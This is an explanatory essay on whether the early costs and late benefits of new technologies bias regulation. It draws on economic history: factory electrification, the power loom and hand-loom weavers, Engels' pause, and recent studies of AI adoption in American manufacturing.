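# Early costs and late benefits of new technology: why gains are hard to forecast and how that affects policy

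## What the argument says and how it can be tested

Governments often have to decide whether to allow, limit or forbid a new technology before anyone knows how large its benefits and costs will be. Economists and writers on technology policy have long argued that these decisions lean towards restriction. Under this argument, called the asymmetry claim, the costs appear early and fall on identifiable people, while the benefits come late, are spread thinly across a population and are hard to predict. Voters and officials respond to what they can see, so they conclude that the rules end up too strict.

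The motor car is an example. In August 1896, a car giving demonstration rides at the Crystal Palace in London struck and killed Bridget Driscoll, the first pedestrian in Britain known to have died that way. An inquest recorded her death. Thirty years later, motor ambulances saved some patients with a ruptured appendix by getting them to a surgeon in time. There must have been many such patients, but nobody can list them, because nobody knows which ones would have died in a horse-drawn ambulance.

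### Three statements in one

The asymmetry claim has three parts: the costs of a new technology come before its benefits, the benefits are harder to predict than the costs, and rules are therefore stricter than they should be. Any of these can be true without the others. A dam's benefits come late but are fairly predictable. Legislators may see only the early costs of a product and still regulate it too little, because its makers have better lobbyists than the people it harms.

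The timing statement can be tested by dating when a technology's harms and its gains first reached large numbers of people. Technologies whose benefits came first count against it, and some scholars think this is the usual order. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, the benefits of an innovation in environmental and safety matters tend to be expected, concrete, immediate and private, while the harms tend to be unexpected, diffuse, delayed and collective. This is the opposite of the asymmetry claim, and it happens because people buy a product for what it does for them now, but a pollutant takes years to build up. Both patterns probably exist. Lost jobs and accidents appear early and slow poisons appear late, and the timing of benefits depends on whether a buyer can enjoy the product at once or whole industries must first reorganize around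 it.

Early harms can also be a poor guide to which harms will last. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard (1908), a peer described the harm that dust from motor traffic did to people in roadside cottages. A Royal Commission had found that the dust was undoubtedly a nuisance and had proposed changing the cars, treating the roads and limiting speed. Sealed road surfaces eventually dealt with most of the dust, but crashes and exhaust remained problems.

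The forecasting statement can be tested by comparing early written predictions of a technology's benefits and harms with what later happened. If the predictions of harm missed by as much, the statement fails. A list of pleasant surprises compiled afterwards proves little, since it leaves out the unpleasant ones. Single misses are easy to find. For example, *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped growth curve to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected use to level off at about 72%. Use in the United States is now about 92%. Adoption was relatively easy to forecast because a share of the population cannot exceed 100%, while what people will do with a technology has no such limit.

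The policy statement is the hardest to test. It requires an estimate of the benefits and harms a looser rule would have produced, and a rule that did more good than harm counts against it. Public hostility alone is weak evidence. Calestous Juma, a Harvard scholar of technology and development, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why do people resist new technologies?* (2016) that opposition grows when people expect the risks soon and the benefits only in the long run. He was describing perceptions, and the passages of his book that appear in Technology Liberation Front's *Book Review* (2016) attribute much of the concern to perceived loss, without firm evidence that a loss has occurred. This supports the claim that public opinion is biased, but not that the bias affects legislation.

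Juma also found hostility where people think that a few will collect the benefits while everybody bears the risks, the opposite of the distribution in the asymmetry claim. The current dispute over AI involves both distributions. Gradient Flow's *Why Data Centers Became the Face of the AI Backlash* describes a data-centre complex in Port Washington that is about two miles long. The neighbours live with the humming and the altered landscape, while the benefits go to users everywhere. Many of the same critics also object that a handful of companies will keep the profits.

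On a rival account, uncertainty makes policy too lax. *Social Control of Technological Risks* summarises this argument by the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who studied resources such as fisheries, where nobody knows the safe level of harvest. They argued that people who profit from a fishery press for an optimistic view of that level, so overfishing persists despite laws against it.

### Bastiat and Amara

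The French economist Frédéric Bastiat gave the argument its classic form in an 1850 essay, available in English from Econlib as *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen*. He wrote that an act or a law has a series of effects, and only the first appears together with its cause. In his example about machines, James Goodfellow pays two workers a franc each, then devises an arrangement of ropes and weights that halves the labour, and dismisses one of them. Everybody sees the dismissed worker, but nobody sees the franc Goodfellow has saved, which he will spend on something else and which will pay a worker somewhere else. Later, competition forces him to cut his price by a franc, and his customers then have the franc to spend. Society gets the old product and something new for the same amount of labour.

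The arithmetic works, but it leaves out a good deal of the history. Bastiat assumed that the spare franc would employ the spare worker, and did not ask how long that takes or whether the new job pays as well as the old one. He was also more even-handed than many who have borrowed from him. In his opening pages he warns that a pleasant first effect often hides a harmful later one, and gives debauchery, sloth and prodigality as examples.

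Amara's law holds that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It comes from Roy Amara, who for many years headed the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates the wording to 1978 and cites a similar maxim that the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider recorded in 1965. In *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, the science writer Matt Ridley found the date and occasion unclear. Amara's former colleague Paul Saffo told him that Amara considered it an observation, not a law.

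Ridley offers examples of both errors. When the draft human genome was announced in 2000, Bill Clinton looked forward to a time when children would know cancer only as a constellation, but ten years later genomics had produced little of medical use. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 the internet would prove no more important to the economy than the fax machine. Ridley chose these cases knowing how they had turned out, so they illustrate the law but don't test it.

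*Amara's Law*, a June 2026 Digitopoly column, offers an explanation for why early forecasts run too high and long-run forecasts too low. Early forecasts are too high because engineers overlook friction from purchasing departments, compatibility checks, training and users with settled routines. Long-run forecasts are too low because thousands of firms then experiment in parallel, and no single person has the knowledge that their experiments will produce. Digital music is an example. The MP3 format solved the technical problem of sending songs over a network, but there was no licensing system or workable means of payment. An observer in the Napster years, when people swapped songs online without paying for them, saw lawsuits and falling record sales. Streaming services took most of the following two decades to assemble.

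Amara's law supports only half of the forecasting claim. If Amara was right, legislators who believe the early predictions will expect too much from a technology, and that enthusiasm leads to lax rules. His law also covers effects in general, so it does not imply that people underestimate distant benefits more than distant harms.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, examined the problem in terms of harm in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes his argument that while a technology is young and easy to control, too little is known about its harmful social consequences to justify controlling it, and by the time those consequences are plain, control has become costly and slow. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*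 (2018) quotes a shorter version, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

Defenders of light regulation often cite the dilemma, but it conflicts with the asymmetry claim in two ways. Collingridge held that nobody can foresee the harms early either, so the forecasting statement loses the contrast it depends on. He also expected control to fail late, once companies, workers and customers depend on a product, so the error he feared most was too little restriction.

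Economists disagreed about this in 2026. In July, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) published a statement in which economists called for work on policies and institutions to begin now. The economist John Cochrane criticized it on a podcast of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He argued that governments should deal with AI's effects on workers if and when they occur, as they did with the dangers of early aircraft, and blamed vague fears for a lost generation of nuclear power and of genetically modified food in Europe. Waiting does little harm if Cochrane is right that problems can be fixed as they come up, but if Collingridge is right, they become harder to fix in the meantime. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, favors waiting because forecasts of technology are unreliable, and prefers that judges adapt general legal principles case by case. That works well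 for harms that a court can later put right, but much less well for irreversible ones.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* finds the dilemma less severe in practice than its starkest versions imply, because a new technology can do damage through familiar mechanisms. Engineers can work out the energy use, combustion gases and waste of a machine that nobody has yet built at scale. Rich countries also managed to clean up cars after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. The article finds risks much harder to manage when they depend on how people respond to an invention, or when the technology is a loosely defined capability with many uses. The asymmetry claim may well hold for physical hazards, since chemistry helps to predict them, while the benefits depend on what thousands of firms think of later. When the harm also depends on human behaviour, it is no longer easier to predict than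 the benefits.

Collingridge advised keeping mistakes correctable. Genus and Stirling list his recommendations, which include keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. They complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work.

### Terms for weighing gains against losses

A counterfactual is what would have happened without the technology, or without the rule that limited it. Suppose road deaths fall by 10% in the year after a new speed limit. If they were already falling by 8% a year, the limit accounts for about two of the ten percentage points. The counterfactual for a new technology usually includes an older way of doing the same job. Without motor ambulances, for example, horse-drawn ambulances would still have carried patients.

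The cost of delay is the benefit lost because a technology arrived later than it could have. If a vaccine would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and reaches patients three years late, the delay leads to 3,000 deaths, minus any that the extra testing prevented. The Cato Institute's *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* extends the idea to products that never appear because a rule discouraged someone from trying. Such losses must sometimes occur, but nobody can count inventions that don't exist, so this version of the argument is about as hard to refute as it is to prove.

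A regulator who must allow or block a technology can make two kinds of error. A false approval allows a technology that does more harm than good, and a false rejection blocks or delays one that would have done more good than harm.

| | Would do more good than harm | Would do more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator allows it | Correct approval: the benefits arrive | False approval: victims appear, some with names |
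| Regulator blocks or delays it | False rejection: people miss a benefit they never knew about | Correct rejection: people escape a harm they never knew about |

The asymmetry claim rests on the contrast between wrongly approving a technology, which makes news, and wrongly rejecting one, which does not. But correct rejections also go unnoticed. Nobody thanks a regulator for a disaster that was prevented, so good rules lack visible beneficiaries just as blocked inventions do.

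Whether a rule is too strict depends on the size of its errors as well as their number. Let *p* be the chance that a technology is beneficial on balance, *B* the net gain if it is, and *H* the net loss if it is not. Allowing it has a higher expected value than blocking it when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means *p* must exceed *H*/(*B* + *H*). If the possible gain and loss are equal, *p* must exceed 50%. If the loss would be nine times the gain, *p* must exceed 90%, and a regulator who applies that standard correctly will block many technologies that would have been beneficial. The formula treats the decision as final. If the regulator can wait and learn more, keeping the choice open has additional value, called option value.

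A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving and that leads to further inventions. Electric power, for example, lit streets, then drove factory motors, then made the domestic refrigerator possible. Fisher and Severini note that economists often classify AI as a general-purpose technology.

Economists measure the effect of such a technology on a whole economy with total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined labour and capital used to make it. They usually calculate TFP growth as the part of output growth that added labour and capital do not account for. Suppose output grows by 4% in a year while hours worked grow by 1% and capital by 3%, and labour earns 70% of national income and capital 30%. The extra inputs account for 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 points of growth, and the other 2.4 points are TFP growth. The measure can mislead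 about when gains occur. In a productivity J-curve, measured productivity first dips and later rises, because early spending on reorganisation does not count as output. Output figures also leave out consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay.

Present value is what a future gain or loss is worth today after discounting at a yearly rate. At a rate *r*, an amount *F* that arrives in *t* years has a present value of *F*/(1 + *r*)^*t*. So 100 received in 30 years is worth about 41 today at 3% a year and about 13 at 7%. A technology that does 25 worth of damage now and yields 100 in 30 years therefore has a net value of about 16 at 3% and about minus 12 at 7%. The choice of discount rate alone determines whether this technology is worth having, and the break-even rate is roughly 4.7%.

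Giving a late benefit less weight than an early cost is therefore not a bias in itself. The asymmetry claim also requires that policymakers discount distant benefits more than a defensible rate would. Discounting reduces the weight of late harms by the same formula, so a high rate makes a technology look better if its benefits come early and its harms come late.

The discount rate has less effect on the loss from delay when benefits would have started soon. Suppose a technology worth 10 a year is delayed by ten years. If its benefits would have begun at once, the loss in present value is about 85 at a 3% rate and 70 at 7%. If they would have begun after 30 years, the loss is about 35 at 3% and 9 at 7%.

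## Electric power in American factories, 1880 to 1930

Economists who expect the benefits of a new technology to come late often cite the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison first sold electric power in 1882, and *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) dates the first use of a motor to drive factory machinery to about 1883. The large gains came about forty years later. According to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright 1999), total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Over that decade it rose by 76% in manufacturing, compared with about 22% in the whole private economy.

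Devine's figures show how far motors had spread by then. He took the two productivity columns from the economist John Kendrick.

| Year | Share of factory drive power that was electric | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

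Motors already supplied more than half of factory power in 1919, yet each unit of capital produced only half as much as it had forty years earlier. The number of motors therefore can't explain the timing of the gains by itself, and the way factories used them also changed.

### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts, typically three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected these line shafts to shorter countershafts, and more belts connected the countershafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. The whole network turned all day, however few machines were working. Friction used up between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power, according to estimates collected by Devine. If a line shaft broke, a whole room stopped.

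The first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. In 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms at the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. It stood in the basement near the engine it had replaced and turned the same shafts. The mill got cheap electricity from a dam upriver, but the weaving floor did not change.

Factories next adopted group drive, in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors and about a mile of shafting in the early 1890s. Managers could switch off an idle department and point each shaft in any direction, which allowed the Keating Wheel Company to build a factory in 1897 with workshops in six separate wings. A typical plant burned 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel usually made up only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so even a 25%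 saving cut total costs by less than 1%.

Under unit drive, every machine had its own motor. This took five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to meet its machine's peak demand, while a shared motor only had to cover the average of its group. But owners could now place machines in the order the work passed through them. Without shafts overhead, cranes could travel anywhere in the building, and there was more light and less grease. Belts no longer slipped, so machines ran at a steady speed. As David and Wright explain, walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, so firms could put up light single-storey buildings in which materials moved in a line without doubling back.

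In 1901 the engineer F.B. Crocker summarised what manufacturers had told technical meetings about switching to electric power. They reported that output often rose by 20 or 30%, or even more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These reports came from enthusiasts, so they probably describe the best cases. But even a quarter of that gain would have been worth far more than the coal saved.

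Sales forecasts had missed this. An engineer at the Crocker-Wheeler Electric Company recalled that many factories bought motors on a promise to cut coal bills by 20 to 60%, then found savings that nobody had promised. By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to become standard for large tools, and one engineer was confident that even very small machines would soon have their own motors. They were right about the direction of change, but it took about two more decades. People close to the work could foresee the kind of benefit long before they could predict when it would arrive, so this case only partly supports the forecasting side of the asymmetry claim.

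### Why the factories waited

One obstacle was that toolmakers in 1901 did not generally build machines to connect directly to a motor. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30% of their range, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend. The supply of electricity was another obstacle. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity. By 1919 they bought it for 57%, because steam turbines and long-distance transmission had made power from utilities cheaper.

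David and Wright attribute the slow spread of unit drive mainly to old buildings. A factory with working shafts and belts was still worth running, and tearing them out to give each machine its own motor did not pay. Unit drive therefore spread mainly through new plants, and many of those were built in the investment boom of the 1920s. Some owners never switched. A former employee of a Maine shoe factory told Devine that it ran its line shafts from electric motors until 1962.

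Government regulation played only a small part in the electrification of factories. David and Wright note that utilities largely escaped regulation by town governments, which helped them build regional networks, and that state-regulated utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms after 1914–1917. Local rules may therefore have delayed cheap power, but they do not estimate by how much.

A newer study, *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020), disputes that the gains were slow. It used census data from 1890 to 1940 on about 140 industries in 134 urban areas. The study compared industries that had needed a lot of power before electricity arrived, such as flour milling, with those that had needed less, both in areas within 70 km of a hydroelectric plant and in areas farther away. If cheap electricity raised productivity, the productivity gap between these industries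 should have widened more near the plants, and it did so as early as 1900. By 1920, labour productivity in an industry at the 75th percentile of energy use had grown about 10% more near hydropower than elsewhere, relative to an industry at the 25th percentile.

When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without considering location, they found the familiar long lag. They conclude that electricity raised productivity slowly across the nation but quickly wherever cheap power was available. If so, much of the delay came from waiting for power lines, which would have been easier to forecast than the slow discovery of better factory layouts, since a planner can see where the lines run. Their account does not fully conflict with David and Wright's, because Fiszbein and colleagues measured output per worker, which also rises when firms buy more machinery, while David and Wright measured TFP.

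Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, compiled state records for North Carolina, where the share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. He followed 714 mills and compared each with itself over time, so that mills that had always been better run would not distort the result. Output and productivity rose in the mills that electrified. The extra machinery and energy accounted for little of the gain in output per worker, as one would expect if reorganisation mattered. But factories were more likely to electrify if they were within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant, and corporations electrified more often than partnerships or sole owners, probably because they could raise the money. Workers' average wages rose, with the largest gains going to the best paid, and labour's share of output fell.

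Electrification explains only part of the surge in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. Damron cites earlier estimates that attribute between a quarter and a half of manufacturing TFP growth from 1919 to 1929 to electrification. David and Wright also point to rising wages. More than a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The war and then legislation ended this mass immigration, and after 1920 the hourly industrial wage, relative to prices, was 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to economise on labour, hire more carefully and keep the workers they had. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups. A general-purpose technology would produce such a broad acceleration, but higher wages would have affected every industry too. David and Wright think electrification and higher wages reinforced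 each other.

### The productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Paul David answered by comparing the computer to the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. His *Computer and Dynamo* presented both as general-purpose engines that a whole economy has to reorganise around. Sceptics replied that the two had little in common, and David later offered further evidence against that view.

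In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue that statisticians count machines as capital when they calculate TFP growth, but mostly miss the intangible capital that firms create by redesigning their processes and training their staff. If *Y* is measured output, *I* the amount of new intangible capital and *φ* its price, true output is *Y* + *φI*.

Leaving out *φI* makes measured TFP growth too low at first and too high later. While firms are reorganising, the statistics count the workers and machines used for that work but not what they produce. Later, when the new processes help to make ordinary goods, the statistics count the goods but not the intangible capital used to make them.

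Suppose a factory has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. The owner moves 10 of them to redesigning the plant for one year, and each one's redesign work is worth as much as the unit he would have made.

| | Workers | Units made | Value of redesign work | Measured output | True output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| During | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| After | 100 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

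Measured output falls by 10% and then rises by 33%, from 90 to 120, while true output stays level and then rises by 20%. Part of that 20% is a return on the redesign. If the new layout contributes 2 units a year, which covers its interest and wear, only about 18 of the 20 points are TFP growth.

Measured and true output both rise by 20% over the whole period. In this simple case, the J-curve changes when the gain appears in the statistics, but not its size. It can't make a technology worthwhile if the benefits never exceed the costs.

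In a real economy firms keep investing, so the error can last. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated its size from the stock market. If investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets, the difference should reflect unrecorded assets. For software and computers, they assumed that each dollar of recorded capital corresponded to ten dollars of market value, a little below what earlier studies had found. On that basis, they estimated that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level, with most of the difference coming from software.

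The figure depends heavily on the assumed ten dollars, and smaller multipliers give smaller corrections. It also depends on investors being right. A share price can be high because buyers are too optimistic or because a company has little competition, and this method would count either as useful investment.

### AI in American factories

The J-curve described so far applies to a whole economy. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) looked for it in individual plants. They worked with the US Census Bureau on surveys covering 2017 and 2021. In the later survey, about 28,500 plants reported whether they used AI for tasks such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting. According to the companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), 22.8% of plants used some AI in 2021. This was mostly software for prediction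 and machine vision, before chatbots came into wide use.

Plants that used more AI produced more, but McElheran and colleagues found that the difference disappeared once they accounted for size and industry. After they also allowed for management, machinery and other digital tools, total factor productivity was 1.33% lower for each additional standard deviation of AI use, roughly the step from an average user to a fairly heavy one.

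A simple comparison can still mislead if better-run plants are the ones that adopt AI. McElheran and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, something that should affect productivity only through its effect on AI use. Their variable was whether a plant's manager had named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. Plants that did not name it used slightly more AI, by 0.083 standard deviations, and had about 6% less value added for a workforce of the same size. If AI caused the whole gap, scaling it up to a full standard deviation of AI use gives a loss of more than half of labour productivity. After accounting for machinery, the loss is about 44% of total factor productivity, with a wide margin of error from about 13% to 65%.

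A loss of 44% would ruin most factories, but McElheran and colleagues apply that figure only to plants whose decision to use AI depended on having the expertise, about 3% of the sample. These plants were more likely than average to belong to a larger firm and to sell online, but 60% less likely to be highly digitised, so they probably had too little good data for AI to learn from.

The estimate also has a weakness, because a manager who has barely thought about AI may not name missing expertise as an obstacle, and that manager's plant may be unproductive for other reasons. McElheran and colleagues checked two kinds of plant where their instrument did not predict AI use, workshops making small custom orders and plants owned by single-plant firms, and found that it did not predict lower productivity there either. This is reassuring but does not rule the problem out, so the direction of the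 effect is more believable than its size.

Their second dataset compares about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2017 with the same firms in 2012, when hardly any used AI. The average loss was about 2% per standard deviation of AI use, and it depended strongly on the firm's age. The coefficients imply no loss for a firm about 13 years old, a loss of about 2% at 25 years and about 4% at 50. Younger firms gained from the start.

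Among plants at least 25 years old, AI use also led managers to drop established routines, such as having shop-floor workers review performance figures. McElheran and colleagues attribute roughly half of the older plants' losses to this, but the April 2025 version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* put the share at one-third, so the figure is not settled. AI use also led to more half-finished goods in stock, more robots and fewer workers in the short run. The dip in these plants is therefore partly a real loss of output, unlike the fall in the worked example, which was only a measurement error because no value was lost when the ten workers left the line.

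Among firms that survived from 2017 to 2021, those that used AI in 2017 grew faster. Each standard deviation of AI use was associated with about 0.8 percentage points more employment growth over the four years, 0.5 points more revenue growth and 0.3 points more growth in output per worker. The gain in output per worker is small compared with an earlier loss of about 2%. The two measures differ somewhat, but the average surviving firm seems to have recovered only a fraction of its loss by 2021. McElheran and colleagues could not tell when the gains would overtake the losses, and their growth figures exclude firms that closed.

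### Telling a dip from a failure

If productivity is expected to fall before it rises, supporters of any disappointing technology can say it is still in the dip. Waiting cannot prove them wrong, since they can always ask for more time. But some of the theory's predictions can be checked earlier.

A dip is the result of investment, so the investment must be large enough to cause it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that unrecorded spending on AI would have had to reach about $107 billion in 2017 to explain that year's shortfall in American growth. That is 2.7 to 4.1 times the recorded spending on AI. They found spending on that scale plausible for 2017 but unlikely for the years before, when firms were spending much less.

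They also tested whether mismeasured intangible investment explained the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004, and it did not. Official TFP growth fell by 1.23 percentage points, from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017. Their corrected series fell by 1.49 points, from 2.20% to 0.71%, because the correction added more to growth in the earlier period than in the later one.

A technology in a dip should also show early successes where conditions are right. Electricity had them in power-intensive industries near dams, and manufacturers were reporting output gains by 1901. If the best-placed users, with new buildings, good data and trained staff, still gain nothing after several years, failure becomes a better explanation than a dip. Industrial AI partly passes this test because young firms gained early, but much of the evidence comes from one research team whose paper is still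 preliminary.

If the dip was partly a measurement error, measured growth should exceed true growth during the upswing, as in the jump from 90 to 120. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that American productivity was entering this "harvest phase" (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). National figures alone can't confirm this, since other things change at the same time, as wages did in the 1920s. The evidence must also show AI adopters pulling ahead of similar firms that did not adopt, counting the adopters that went out of business. If AI users closed more often than their competitors, faster growth among the survivors could hide a loss for the group as a whole.

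## The power loom and the hand-loom weavers

Wages rose in the North Carolina mills that switched to electricity. A century earlier, cotton weavers working in British cottages lost most of their income as weaving moved into factories, and many grew old or died before British wages rose much.

Hand-loom weaving grew into a large trade because spinning was mechanised first. In the 1780s, factories flooded Britain with cheap yarn, and manufacturers needed weavers to turn it into cloth. The economic historian Robert Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that a weaver in the 1770s earned about 70% as much as a building labourer. From 1793 to 1817, weavers earned on average 93% more than they would have at that ratio.

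Hand-loom weavers' high pay made even a poor machine that could replace them worth building. William Horrocks's power loom of 1802 passed the thread across the cloth about 35 times a minute, while a good hand weaver averaged 65. But a factory could run the loom for 12 to 14 hours a day with lower-paid women, and a new machine for preparing the yarn cut costs further. Allen calculates that the loom broke even at 33 passes a minute. If weavers' pay had stayed at its old ratio, cloth would have been cheaper, and the loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to break even, a speed engineers reached only around 1820.

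Allen also gives figures for the spread of the new looms.

| Year | Share of cotton cloth woven by power | Power looms | Hand-loom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 0% | hundreds | 184,000 |
| 1812 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,150 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |

The economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that weavers' pay fell from 240 old pence (one pound) a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830, while cotton factory workers earned about 120 in both 1806 and 1820. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly pay would buy. The average across the four foods fell from 281 pounds in weight around 1800 to 103 pounds around 1820. Weavers had petitioned for the inquiry and may have exaggerated, but observers with no sympathy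 for them described the same decline.

The power loom was only one cause of the fall in hand-loom weavers' pay. By 1820 their pay had already fallen by 59%, yet power looms wove only a tenth of the cloth. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to take up, so 56,000 more people had joined the trade since 1806 and were competing for the same orders. War had also disrupted exports. Pay would probably have fallen without the power loom, though not as far or for as long. The power loom's effect is clearer after 1820. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a cottage weaver.

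Most weavers stayed in the trade anyway, and about 240,000 remained in 1831. Some refused to give up their independence for factory discipline. But weavers also had few other jobs to move to, since factories employed only 11,000 people in weaving in 1820 and preferred women and children, whom they could pay less.

### The machine-breakers and Parliament

In March 1811 knitters in Nottinghamshire began smashing stocking frames in the name of an invented leader called Ned Ludd. The frames were an old technology, and the knitters objected mainly to employers who used them to make shoddy goods for low pay. In 1812 the attacks spread to Yorkshire, where skilled finishers of woollen cloth broke the machines that were replacing them, and to Lancashire, where crowds attacked power-loom mills at Middleton and Westhoughton. Outbreaks continued until 1816.

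Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged seventeen men. Parliament put no new limits on the machines. It had rejected a minimum wage for cotton weavers in 1808, and in 1809 had repealed the old laws on the woollen trade, including a ban on one type of finishing machine.

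This is hard to reconcile with the usual political explanation for excessive restriction. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. A worker whose livelihood is at risk has a strong reason to campaign against power looms, while a buyer who saves a few pence on a shirt has little reason to campaign for them, and would get the cheaper shirt even if other people did all the campaigning. Politicians should therefore hear more from the workers who stand to lose than from the buyers who stand to gain.

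But in this case the losers were nearly a quarter of a million weavers, who worked in scattered cottages in a trade that anybody could join. The factory owners were few and rich, so by Olson's logic they had the advantage in organising. The asymmetry claim is incomplete, because some of the gains from a technology go to its owners and are not thinly spread.

The law also kept the weavers weak. Acemoglu and Johnson note that fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832 and that the government stopped workers from bargaining together. Nobody enforced those laws against employers, who reportedly agreed not to hire each other's former workers. When perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester in 1819 to demand political reform, the authorities broke up the meeting by force. Better-connected industries could get protection. Early in the eighteenth century, British wool and silk producers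 secured limits on cotton cloth imports.

Britain's legislators could see the harm the machines were causing from riots, petitions and committee reports, but they chose not to restrict the machines. Visible early harm leads to restriction only if the people harmed have some influence over those who make the rules.

### Engels' pause

Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009) finds that the average British worker gained little while the weavers were losing. Output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. The pause is named after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

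Allen explains the pause by a shortage of capital. In his model, better techniques have the same effect as a larger workforce, which needs more mills, machines and houses. Workers could not easily replace capital at the time, so capital became scarce and its owners earned more from it. The annual return on capital rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth, and the share of national income going to profits roughly doubled. Owners saved about a fifth of their profits, while workers on average saved nothing, so the extra profits paid for more investment. Once the supply of capital had caught up, wages grew along with output.

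He checked this by changing one part of the model at a time. Without population growth, wages kept up with output and the pause disappeared. Without the faster technical progress, there was no growth to share. The population kept growing quickly after 1860, when wages were rising, so population growth cannot have caused the pause by itself.

The dispute about wages is mainly about prices, since historians broadly agree on what workers earned in cash. The economic historian Gregory Clark estimated bread prices from the price of wheat, while Allen used the prices people paid for a standard loaf. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's method because he had direct evidence that the quality of the loaf did not change. Clark's index shows real wages rising by 51% between 1815 and 1851, and Allen's shows 25%. When Allen put Clark's wages into his model, he still found a pause, but a milder one.

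The strongest challenge comes from Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*. He corrects the growth in output per worker from 46% to 39%, and lists estimates of 12%, 18%, 35% and 46.5% for real wage growth between 1780 and 1840. Depending on the estimate, wages lagged far behind output per worker or not at all. Using Allen's wage figures, Crafts finds that wages rose by 27% between 1770 and 1840 when adjusted for the prices of what workers bought, and by 40% when adjusted for the prices of what Britain produced. Output per worker rose by 44% over the same period.

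The two figures differ because cotton cloth and other manufactured goods became much cheaper, while workers spent most of their money on things such as food and rent. The second figure determines how much of the national income went to workers, and it implies that their share hardly changed, while profits gained at the expense of landowners. Living standards still lagged behind output, so Crafts's correction weakens the claim that capitalists took the workers' share more than it weakens the claim that workers waited a long time for better lives. He also calls the effect of mechanisation on the hand-loom weavers devastating, and their case does not depend on who is right about the average worker.

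### Why Ricardo changed his mind

David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the time, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. The history of spinning seemed to support him, because the boom in weaving had created a lot of work. In 1821 he added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, in which he wrote that his opinions had "undergone a considerable change".

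In his example, a capitalist spends £13,000 a year employing workers and makes a profit of £2,000. One year he sets half of them to building a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 worth of food and other necessities. His profit is the same as before, but once he has taken it out of the necessities, he has only £5,500 left to pay workers the following year, so many of them lose their jobs.

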